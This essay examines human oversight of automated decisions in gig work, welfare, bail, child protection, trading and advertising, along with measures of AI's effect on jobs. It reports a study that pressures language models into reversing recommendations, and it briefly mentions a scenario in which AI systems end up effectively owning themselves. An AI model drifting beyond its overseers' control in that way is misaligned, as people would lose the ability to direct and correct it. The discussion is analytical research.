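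Uber told reporters that its policies now include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. Software could still suspend a driver before a person reviews the decision. The reviewer could then reverse the suspension but not prevent it. A driver who works 40 hours a week at the study's average of £15.98 per logged-in hour would lose almost £1,280 during a mistaken two-week suspension, and reopening the account would not return the money.

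### The Platform Work Directive after the deadline

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, even if the suspension is temporary. Platforms must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks.

The directive also tries to keep human review from becoming a formality. Reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and platforms may not dismiss them for doing so. These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but the directive does not specify how many cases one reviewer may handle. The rules for pay and dispatch are looser because nobody could approve every offer to every driver. Platforms must explain how the pay and dispatch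 systems work and evaluate how they affect workers at least every two years, but drivers get no vote on what the software optimizes.

Only four EU countries wrote these rules into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Simet and Bacciarelli (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*) named three of them the day before the deadline: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. They said that about half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). In Germany, the chamber that represents the states was still asking the government for a draft bill that autumn (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

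On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Until they do, drivers generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. A driver suspended in Berlin must still rely on the General Data Protection Regulation. The French drivers' complaints under that regulation led to a fine four years after the conduct ended. The directive does not cover British drivers, including the 258 in the Oxford study.

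## Caseworkers and judges who review computed scores

Uber could not show the Dutch appeal judges how often its reviewers changed an automated suspension. Some public offices keep better records. Job centers, courts and child-welfare agencies have kept their staff and left them the formal right to decide, while software supplies a score or recommendation for each person. Researchers can compare the software's recommendations with the officials' decisions.

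The official's review is an approval gate at which agreeing with the score takes less effort than disagreeing. Typically she sees the score alongside the file and can accept it with no further work, but to override it she may have to write down a reason or ask a supervisor.

### Polish job centers

From 2014 to 2019, job centers across Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how the software scored 24 items from 0 to 8 points each, using registration data and answers that a clerk entered during an interview. More than 22 points put a person in the second profile, which offered the widest range of training and subsidized work. More than 59 put them in the third, whose members in practice lost access to most programs but kept free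 health insurance without having to look for work.

A person received 4 points for registering mainly to get health insurance, 4 more for saying they would not have registered if they already had insurance, and 7 for expecting the job center to find them work. These answers added up to 15 points, although none of them measures a skill.

Clerks could change the profile, but they had to justify their decision only if they changed it, and they changed fewer than 4% of profiles. Yet in an official evaluation, 44% of job center staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why clerks who criticized the algorithm still rarely overruled it. They point to ambiguous policy,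 electronic surveillance, office management, working conditions and differences between individual clerks.

They also found that clerks worked around the software without openly correcting it. Suppose a man has 62 points, including 7 for expecting the job center to find him work. If the clerk instead records that he needs the center's support, his score drops to 55 and he moves from the third profile to the second. The statistics show no override. The 4% figure therefore understates the clerks' influence by an unknown amount.

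The ministry had more influence over classifications than the clerks. Its staff adjusted the formula so that about 60% of unemployed people would fall into the second profile and 20% into each of the others. In 2015 they changed the target shares to 70% and 15%. The ministry estimated that this change affected the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed. That is over twice the share whose classification clerks openly changed. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government dropped the system the following year.

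### Kentucky judges who returned to old habits

Judges in Kentucky were much less deferential. A 2011 law required them to consider a risk score when setting bail, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. In the following months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

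The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* estimates that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. This increase is smaller than Stevenson's figure, probably because some defendants whom judges now released without bail would previously have paid it and been released anyway. The median judge followed the recommendation to release without money bail for only 37% of these defendants.

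According to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that local judges in Harris County, Texas, also departed from release recommendations, as much as 66% of the time.

A general human tendency to obey computers cannot explain the behavior of both the Polish clerks and the American judges. A judge has more status and independence than a clerk. Many American judges also face elections, so they may worry more about voters than about disagreeing with the software.

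### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

A high override rate does not show whether officials override the right recommendations, but a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to find out. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, software has used public records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely a child is to need placement outside the home or to be the subject of another report. If the placement score is at least 18, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

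For some cases, the software used incorrect inputs and displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff had investigated 66% of all cases labeled mandatory, but 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with underestimated scores and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right, as more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores led the agency to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the others.

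The staff did take the software into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labeled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The score changed which families received a visit, while the overall share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%.

De-Arteaga and her coauthors suggest that staff did well because they could still open the original records and had learned the job before the score existed. But the study defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the software should have calculated. Staff had access to much of the data the software should have used, so the result shows that people can catch data faults. It is weaker evidence that they could catch a bad prediction that was calculated correctly.

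People without that access or experience did worse in a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who gave online participants short profiles of criminal defendants and asked them to predict who would miss a court date or be arrested again. Participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. They could not reliably tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. High scores also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were not judges and no defendant's freedom depended on their predictions, so the experiment is better evidence about untrained people than about courts.

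### Why officials go along with a score

Officials may defer for several reasons, which a simplified calculation can separate. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that a recommendation is wrong. Correcting a real error is worth v to her. Any departure costs her c in time and effort, and a mistaken one also brings her b in blame. She departs if

p × v − (1 − p) × b > c

If v is 10, c is 2 and b is zero, she departs from the recommendation once she thinks it is more than 20% likely to be wrong.

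Time limits raise c. If more paperwork and a full waiting room raise it from 2 to 5, the official must be more than 50% sure. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too heavily on software.

Performance targets can penalize employees for departing from a computed score even when they are right to do so. The best-known allegation concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, which is about five hours on a 20-day stay. Families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth that November, alleging that the company used the program to override doctors. UnitedHealth said that the program was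 only a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. The families also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the other 998 denials.

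Blame for a mistaken departure has an even larger effect in the example. If c stays at 2 but b rises from zero to 10, the official needs to be more than 60% sure. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that officials may leave a system's output in place because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves right.

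A recommendation can also protect an official who follows it. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions, some made with an algorithmic recommendation and some without. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that this happened even when the algorithm's prediction of risk was unchanged. So the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judges, because they could share responsibility for a bad outcome.

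Fear of blame can also lead judges to depart from computed scores. Voters may hear about it if a released defendant commits a crime, but they will never learn that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. The Marshall Project's *Kentucky's Protracted Struggle to Get Rid of Bail* (2015) describes a judge who set bail at $10,000 for a murder defendant whom the tool rated low-risk. He later called himself "cowardly" and said he should have released the man without money bail. A colleague raised the bail to $50,000 and defended judges' discretion.

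An official without independent information has no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. If she knows only that the software is wrong 5% of the time, p is 0.05 in every case, and in the first example she would never depart from the recommendation. But having access to the evidence does not guarantee that people will use it. The EDPS report cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists examined 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Although they could see the images themselves, their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

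An official may also defer because the software predicts better than she can. In that case p is low for a good reason, and more time or protection from blame would not change most of her decisions. Time limits, targets and fear, by contrast, can make her approve a recommendation she believes is wrong.

### What newer studies add

Much of the field evidence comes from simple scores introduced before 2020. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 journal article, returns to the Polish case and argues that earlier research focused too much on the limits of human thinking. It identifies policy, the organization, professionalism and the technology as other influences on oversight. This suggests that training clerks to be more skeptical would achieve little if their managers still discouraged them from departing from the scores, though the evidence again comes from one country's discontinued system.

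A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, offers stronger evidence about whether scores help. The court provided a pretrial risk score in some cases and withheld it in others. Results published in 2025 showed that the score did not significantly improve the judge's bail decisions. The researchers also calculated that replacing the judge with either the score or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. The language model was much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the finding about it may be out of date.

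Language models can also mislead trained professionals. Qazi and colleagues reported a 2025 experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a ChatGPT model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who received correct advice. No group worked without advice, so the experiment shows the harm from bad advice but not whether the doctors would have done better alone.

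More accurate models will make fewer such errors, but people may then check them less, as Aghion and Tirole's model implies. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "calibration debt" to mean a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. They argue, plausibly but without measurements, that repeated good results increase people's trust, while severe failures may be too rare to reduce it. They recommend that operators justify important decisions in their own words and see the exact passages that support a factual claim.

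Those measures matter more for a language model than for a score from 1 to 20, because the model can write a persuasive reason for whatever it recommends. It can also summarize the file, and an official who reads only the summary loses her independent source of information. The screeners in Allegheny County saw a number without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that displaying the inputs might have helped staff discover the fault, or might have discouraged them from opening the records that held the correct information. A fluent summary could have either effect, and there is still little field evidence from caseworkers or judges on which is more common.

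### When departures make decisions worse

Where researchers can check the outcomes, overriding a computed score often makes the decision worse, so an override is not always a sign of healthy independence.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could make exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. After the companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, which suggests they weren't making those exceptions because they knew something the test had missed. How long an employee stays is only one measure of a good hire, but high turnover was a serious cost in these jobs.

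Bail decisions are harder to assess because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The defendants a lenient judge releases provide evidence of how those a strict judge jails might have behaved.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed ways to measure judges' overrides despite the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges in their study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, reports that the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to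 detain one.

Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode low- and moderate-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

These results seriously weaken the case for having officials override software more often, but the remaining 10% of judges in the bail study beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to dramatic events. The Wisconsin trial also found that a judge could do better than a score, so whether overrides improve decisions depends on the court and the software as well as the person.

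An official may also have a legitimate aim that the score does not cover. A risk score can estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, but not how much a week in jail would harm his children. Child-welfare staff also have to consider recent investigations and available resources. Such aims can justify departing from some recommendations, but officials can also easily use them to excuse a bad prediction. A record of the official's reasons would help distinguish the two.

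### Accuracy and the power to refuse

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of a justified override. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on a certain night, as he does nearly every week, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Most of the judges in the bail study seem to have thought they had this kind of information when they did not.

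An official who understands this might follow a good score in 98% of cases and depart from it only when she has important information that the software lacks. She would still have authority over the cases in which she followed the score, provided that she had time to look for such information and could act on it without punishment. A clerk who agrees just as often because a manager monitors every departure would have the same formal right to depart but much less real authority. The two would act differently when a case involved important information missing from the score.

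Offices can protect officials' power to reject a score without encouraging careless overrides. They could require a short reason for overrides and for a sample of decisions that follow the score, so that agreeing is not always easier. They could also tell officials how their past overrides turned out, which might help the weaker judges override less often. Both measures take time, and outcomes are often missing for people an official turned away or jailed.

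Reviewers need what Sterz and colleagues call causal power as well as good judgment. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize grades after the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS report, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The government abandoned the computed grades within days of their release, after students protested in the streets.

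In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that laws often require human oversight without evidence that people can provide it, and that these requirements make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. He wants agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt the software. Poland did run a trial in 24 job centers in 2013, but the ministry used the results to adjust the formula until the three profiles had the sizes it wanted.

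## Whether control passed to engineers, executives or machines

Polish job-center clerks lost authority to the ministry, which wrote the scoring formula and adjusted it to get the totals it wanted. In other workplaces it is harder to tell who gained control. Some sociologists think it has passed to the people who write software. Another view is that it lies with the executives and suppliers who choose what the software is for and can withdraw it. Nobody may have gained control, because the software's behavior follows from data, targets and competition that no person directs.

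### The "coding elite" and high-frequency traders

Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade argue in *The Society of Algorithms* (2021) that a "coding elite" has gained power through its technical control of software and data. They say software companies are claiming tasks that once belonged to professionals in medicine, criminal justice, education and other fields, and that legitimacy is passing from the professional to the "coder-king". Their elite includes both programmers and the chief executives and investors who pay for the code, so the thesis does not distinguish between these groups.

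The case that control passed to engineers is stronger in high-frequency trading than in most industries. *Material Signals* (MacKenzie, 2018) drew on interviews with 194 people in and around financial markets, 54 of them high-frequency traders. Their firms' algorithms made about half of all purchases and sales of American shares, yet most of the firms were new, small and highly specialized, and the big banks were not prominent among them. MacKenzie notes in *How Algorithms Interact* (2019) that the same people often develop trading algorithms and trade with them. At such a firm, one small group can choose the strategy, write the code and watch the results.

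The same interviews show how little freedom these groups have. One trader said in 2011 that an algorithm could take five microseconds (millionths of a second) to respond to a simple signal, but by 2016 it had to respond in less than one. A firm that offers shares for sale has to withdraw its offer as soon as the price rises elsewhere, or a faster firm will buy at the old price. A specialist in this kind of trading told MacKenzie that the need for speed was "almost without exception defensive". In 2010, a cable opened between Chicago and New Jersey. Firms paid $176,000 a month for its fastest fibers, reportedly under five-year contracts they could not cancel, but microwave links were faster from 2011.

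Other people's decisions also determine what an algorithm can achieve. Prices of share-index futures in Chicago usually move slightly before share prices in New Jersey, which is why the cable was valuable. MacKenzie traces this signal to the division of American markets between two federal regulators. In foreign exchange, large banks persuaded trading venues to give the banks' algorithms up to a second to decide whether to complete a trade, known as "last look". High-frequency firms accounted for about a tenth of near-immediate currency trading, compared with half of share trading. Coding skill is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

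### Executives and the suppliers behind them

In *How is digitization changing work?*, Shreeharsh Kelkar argues against Burrell and Fourcade that programmers often carry out somebody else's ideas and may have little say in which features a product has. He also cites research by Sarah Brayne and Claire Maiers, who found that police officers and clinicians in neonatal intensive care did not use digital systems as the designers intended. He writes that some workers do lose control while others keep it.

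An executive can overrule a programmer by changing the objective, cancelling the project or buying a different system. But an executive who buys a language model also takes on choices its supplier has already made. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) uses its title term for the range of recommendations a model can realistically produce after its supplier trains it to follow values such as safety and honesty. The customer can rewrite the model's instructions, and employees can rephrase their questions, but neither can undo the training.

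Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas, each with two options. In one, contamination in a food product is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing while it monitors the problem or stop until it finds the source. Park put each dilemma to each model 50 times in neutral terms. He then added pressure from shareholders, an approaching bankruptcy or competitors, and collected 50 more answers for each. He counted a reversal when a model at first favored the option closer to its supplier's values but chose the other more than half the time under pressure.

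An early version of Llama, without Meta's later training, reversed in 67% of the eligible tests. The trained version reversed in 8.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in 25% and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.7%.

Park also calculates how far a model's behavior would have to move for a reversal. If p is the probability that it picks its preferred option when asked neutrally, the minimum shift is

−½ × ln[4p(1 − p)]

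The shift a customer needs to change a model's preference between two options is zero if the model picks each half the time. It rises to 0.51 if the model picks one option 90% of the time, and to 1.61, about three times as large, at 99%. The supplier's training limits how large a shift the customer can make.

The comparison between the two Llama versions is the best evidence, because the underlying model and the questions were the same. But the early version was often close to indifferent, so its reversals may show that it had no firm preference rather than useful flexibility. Park also kept the prompts deliberately simple, and a detailed company policy might have moved the trained models further. All four models were small. The results show that suppliers' defaults can be hard to override, but they don't support Park's stronger claim that better prompting cannot solve the problem.

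A supplier's training can also change whose interests a model puts first. When Park asked the models to rank five groups affected by a business decision, the early Llama put shareholders first in 69% of answers, and the trained version did so in 28%. The share that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. Many people would prefer the trained version's ranking, but a company could adopt either without knowing it.

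The company still decides how much the advice counts. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models that choice as

decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

where the reference comes from a process that the organization has validated independently, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI recommends spending $10 million on safety and the company's own process recommends $4 million. With α at 0.5 the company spends $7 million, and with α at zero it ignores the supplier's model altogether. That option is only available while the company still has a process of its own. Park warns that organizations that send their most contested decisions to a model may lose the ability to settle them internally.

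### Results that nobody planned

Even a supplier may not know exactly where its model's limits lie, because they emerge from training on large and varied data. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) compare machine learning with bureaucracy, which also sorts people into categories, and with markets, which also adjust through feedback. A category that a program derives from past data may have no author who can be asked to defend it, unlike one that an official writes into a rulebook.

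Suppose a bank's software learns from a few bad loans to reject every applicant from a certain district. The bank then never finds out which of them would have repaid, so the next version of the software also rejects applicants from the district, even though nobody decided to exclude it.

Competition can have a similar effect across many firms, as in the 2010 flash crash. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing more decisions to AI systems and suggest that some systems may eventually effectively own themselves.

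But the bank's managers may still be able to change a result that nobody planned. They could approve a random sample of applicants from the district and train the software on the outcomes. Because they could do this, they would be responsible for the exclusion if they knew about it and left it in place.

### Three conditions for control

One way to decide between these views is to ask whether a given group can predict the system's behavior, change it on purpose, and bear the cost of the change even if rivals don't make it. If engineers can do all three without anyone's permission, the coding-elite thesis is right about that system. If they need the consent of an executive or a supplier, that executive or supplier has control. If no group can do all three, nobody controls the system, even though many people may have access to it.

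A manager can control an automated system without predicting every output. In fraud detection, for example, it is enough to know roughly how many more payments a stricter threshold will block.

The condition about cost accounts for competition. Suppose a trading firm could save $3 million a year by no longer buying faster equipment. If it did so alone, it would lose $12 million of business to faster rivals and be $9 million worse off. If every firm did the same, it might lose only $1 million and be $2 million better off. The owners know how to slow their software and what would happen if they did, but they cannot afford to do it alone.

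### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Engineers can have full access to a system and still be unable to predict what a change will do. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million this way. The order that settled the case, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), reconstructs the failure. (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings.)

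Like Citigroup's algorithm, Knight's order router split parent orders into child orders. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, so that customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

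At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, the eighth server started sending child orders and did not stop because it had no working counter. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

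Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which source the trades were coming from.

The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. One attempted fix was to remove the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a reasonable guess because that code was the most recent change. But incoming orders still carried the flag and Power Peg was still on those servers, so the fault spread to them.

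In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the engineers had formal authority over the router but little real authority for most of those 45 minutes, because they could change the code but not predict the result. Disconnecting the router would have required much less understanding, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do so. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of the failure.

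Knight's managers had a better chance to prevent the failure. In October 2011, one trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its controls would stop wrong orders from other systems. An automatic limit on the whole firm's position could have stopped the router in 2012 before anyone found the fault. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its 2012 loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule requiring such controls.

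The eighth server at Knight was running instructions that people had written years earlier and forgotten to remove, so it would be misleading to say that a machine had taken control. The case is much better evidence that a system can end up under nobody's control than that software can take control of it.

### Who passes the test in trading, moderation and advertising

| Group and decision | Can it predict the effect? | Can it change the behavior on purpose? | Can it bear the cost alone? |
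|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's engineers, repairing the router | No | They could change the code, but made the fault worse | Probably |
| A high-frequency firm, slowing its own trading | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Meta's executives, rewriting moderation rules | In total, but less well for smaller languages | Yes | Mostly |
| Google, changing how automated bidding works | In general, but less well for small accounts | Yes | Mostly |

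The owners of a high-frequency trading firm control its algorithm but not the competition it faces. Outsiders can sometimes change how all the firms behave. American prosecutors brought the first criminal case for spoofing, or placing fake orders, in October 2014. A Chicago trader told MacKenzie that his firm's algorithms detected far fewer fake orders over the next three weeks. This is one firm's observation, but it suggests that the threat of prison can influence how people program their algorithms.

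In moderation and advertising, control lies mainly with executives. Meta's leaders loosened its content rules in 2025, and Google changed how advertisers' existing targets work in 2026. Engineers did the technical work in both cases, but there is no sign that they chose the goals. Both companies could expect to keep most of their customers, because an advertiser or user who leaves loses access to the people who stay.

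Executives at the same company may have more control over some decisions than others. Meta's executives can rewrite a moderation rule without much concern for competitors, but they might not feel free to stop investing in AI while other companies continue. A company's leaders can therefore have great power over the people who depend on their software but little say over how fast their industry automates.

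### Restraining a few people or coordinating many

If a few people control a system, the remedy is to make them answer to others. Courts can review their decisions, competition authorities can limit their market power, and customers can demand information or a say in changes. Park proposes procurement standards, audits and contractual rights over how suppliers train their models. All of these measures assume that the people under pressure can act differently.

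That assumption fails when competition determines the result. A fine large enough to make one trading firm slow down would mostly shift its business to the others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is not enough to make each AI system follow its designers' intentions. In the speed race, for example, every firm's algorithm could do exactly what its owners wanted, and the owners would still have to keep buying faster equipment unless a rule bound all of them at once.

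The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed such a rule in 2015. Exchanges would collect orders for a fraction of a second and then match them together in an auction, so arriving a microsecond earlier would rarely matter. In the example above, a rule like this could turn the firm's $9 million loss from slowing down into a $2 million gain.

Measures that reduce concentrated power can make coordination between firms harder, and the reverse is also true. Breaking up a dominant company takes power away from its executives but creates rivals that may each be less able to afford a costly precaution. Letting a regulator halt every firm's software solves the coordination problem by concentrating power in the regulator. Narrow powers reduce that danger. For example, a regulator might be able to stop trading only when prices cross a published threshold, and have to justify any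 longer halt in court.

People who profit from an uncontrolled race may also use their influence to keep it going. Trading firms can pay exchanges around $20,000 a month for a faster connection, which gives exchanges a reason to oppose auctions that would make speed less valuable. Exchanges also opposed an earlier reform, a single electronic order book for the whole American share market, which prominent economists supported in the late 1970s. According to MacKenzie, the New York Stock Exchange and most of its smaller competitors saw the plan as a threat to their existence and successfully promoted a network that kept them separate instead.

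## What employment statistics and task-exposure indices leave out

Researchers who study automation rely mostly on job counts and task-exposure indices, which are suited to the questions about labor they were designed to answer. But labor statistics would not show Google's new treatment of advertisers' targets or the Polish ministry's changes to its scoring formula, because neither organization had to hire or dismiss anyone to make the change.

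### From a list of tasks to a score

Most exposure indices start from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the work of each occupation. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published an index in 2021 that uses O\*NET's list of 52 human abilities, such as understanding speech or keeping a hand steady. They asked online gig workers how closely ten uses of AI, including translation and image recognition, related to each ability, and added up the answers. An occupation's score is the average for its abilities, weighted by how much each matters in the job. Judges score near the top and dancers near the bottom. The index does not distinguish AI that replaces a judge from AI that helps one.

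Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks directly in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). In the middle version of their index, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It scores 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Both people and OpenAI's GPT-4 did the rating. A general formula for an occupation with n tasks is

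exposure = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where r is a task's rating and w is its weight, which reflects how much the task matters in the job. The following ratings and weights are invented, for someone who reviews applications for payment.

| Task | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the form for missing details | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Compare the application with records | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
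| Decide whether to pay | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Write to the applicant | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Meet applicants in person | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | | 12 |

The reviewer's exposure is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. This counts two tasks at 0.5 because a model needs extra software to do them. A researcher who counted them at 0 would get 35%, and one who counted them at 1 would get 85%.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. For example, an employer might leave an exposed task with its staff because a mistake would be too expensive. An exposure score of 60% for reviewers therefore does not mean that 60% of them will lose their jobs.

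When machines take over part of a job, the effect on employment and wages depends on which tasks they take. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that both consisted largely of routine work 40 years ago. Software took over the simpler parts of an accounting clerk's job, such as filing and basic arithmetic. Employment fell by 32%, and wages rose by 39% because the remaining work required more expertise. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices. More people could then do the job, so employment grew by 175% while wages fell by 13%. An index that only counts automated tasks could give both occupations the same score.

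### What people delegate to Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index measures how people use AI rather than which tasks it could perform. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, uses software to match sampled conversations to O\*NET tasks. In a report on one million conversations from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) estimated that in about 49% of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had been performed with Claude.

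The index also sorts conversations by how the user and Claude work together. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a whole task ("translate this document") or mainly asks for adjustments to the result. It counts a conversation as augmented if the user develops the work with Claude, has Claude check it, or is trying to learn.

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that 57% of conversations on Claude's website were augmented in January 2025. That share had fallen to about 47% by the September 2025 report of Anthropic's *Economic Index*, which also reported that the share of conversations delegating a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. The augmented share then rose to 52% in November 2025, when 45% of conversations were automated, according to Anthropic, and to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

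Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more. Automated use still dominated this traffic in November 2025, but it fell sharply by February. The fall is hard to interpret because Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, splits a job into many small requests that the index labels separately. A programmer could delegate as much as before and still produce a different mix of labels.

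A user can delegate work while delegating few of the decisions in it. Translating a document counts as automated use, but the original text largely determines the result, whereas building a website leaves the model many more choices. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared its products on a separate 1-to-5 scale of how much Claude decides on its own. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than Claude's chat and office tools. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when asking for the same kinds of output. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in the chat and office tools but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

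This scale comes closer to measuring decision authority than an exposure score does, but it covers only what happens inside the conversation. Someone who gives a single prompt may edit the post heavily before publishing it, and someone who goes through 13 rounds may be following a manager's instructions throughout.

### Young workers and missing office jobs

The best-known evidence that AI has affected employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data on millions of workers from ADP, a large American payroll company, and grouped occupations by AI exposure scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, or by 16% in the paper's November 2025 revision. Employment of older workers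 in the same occupations held steady or grew.

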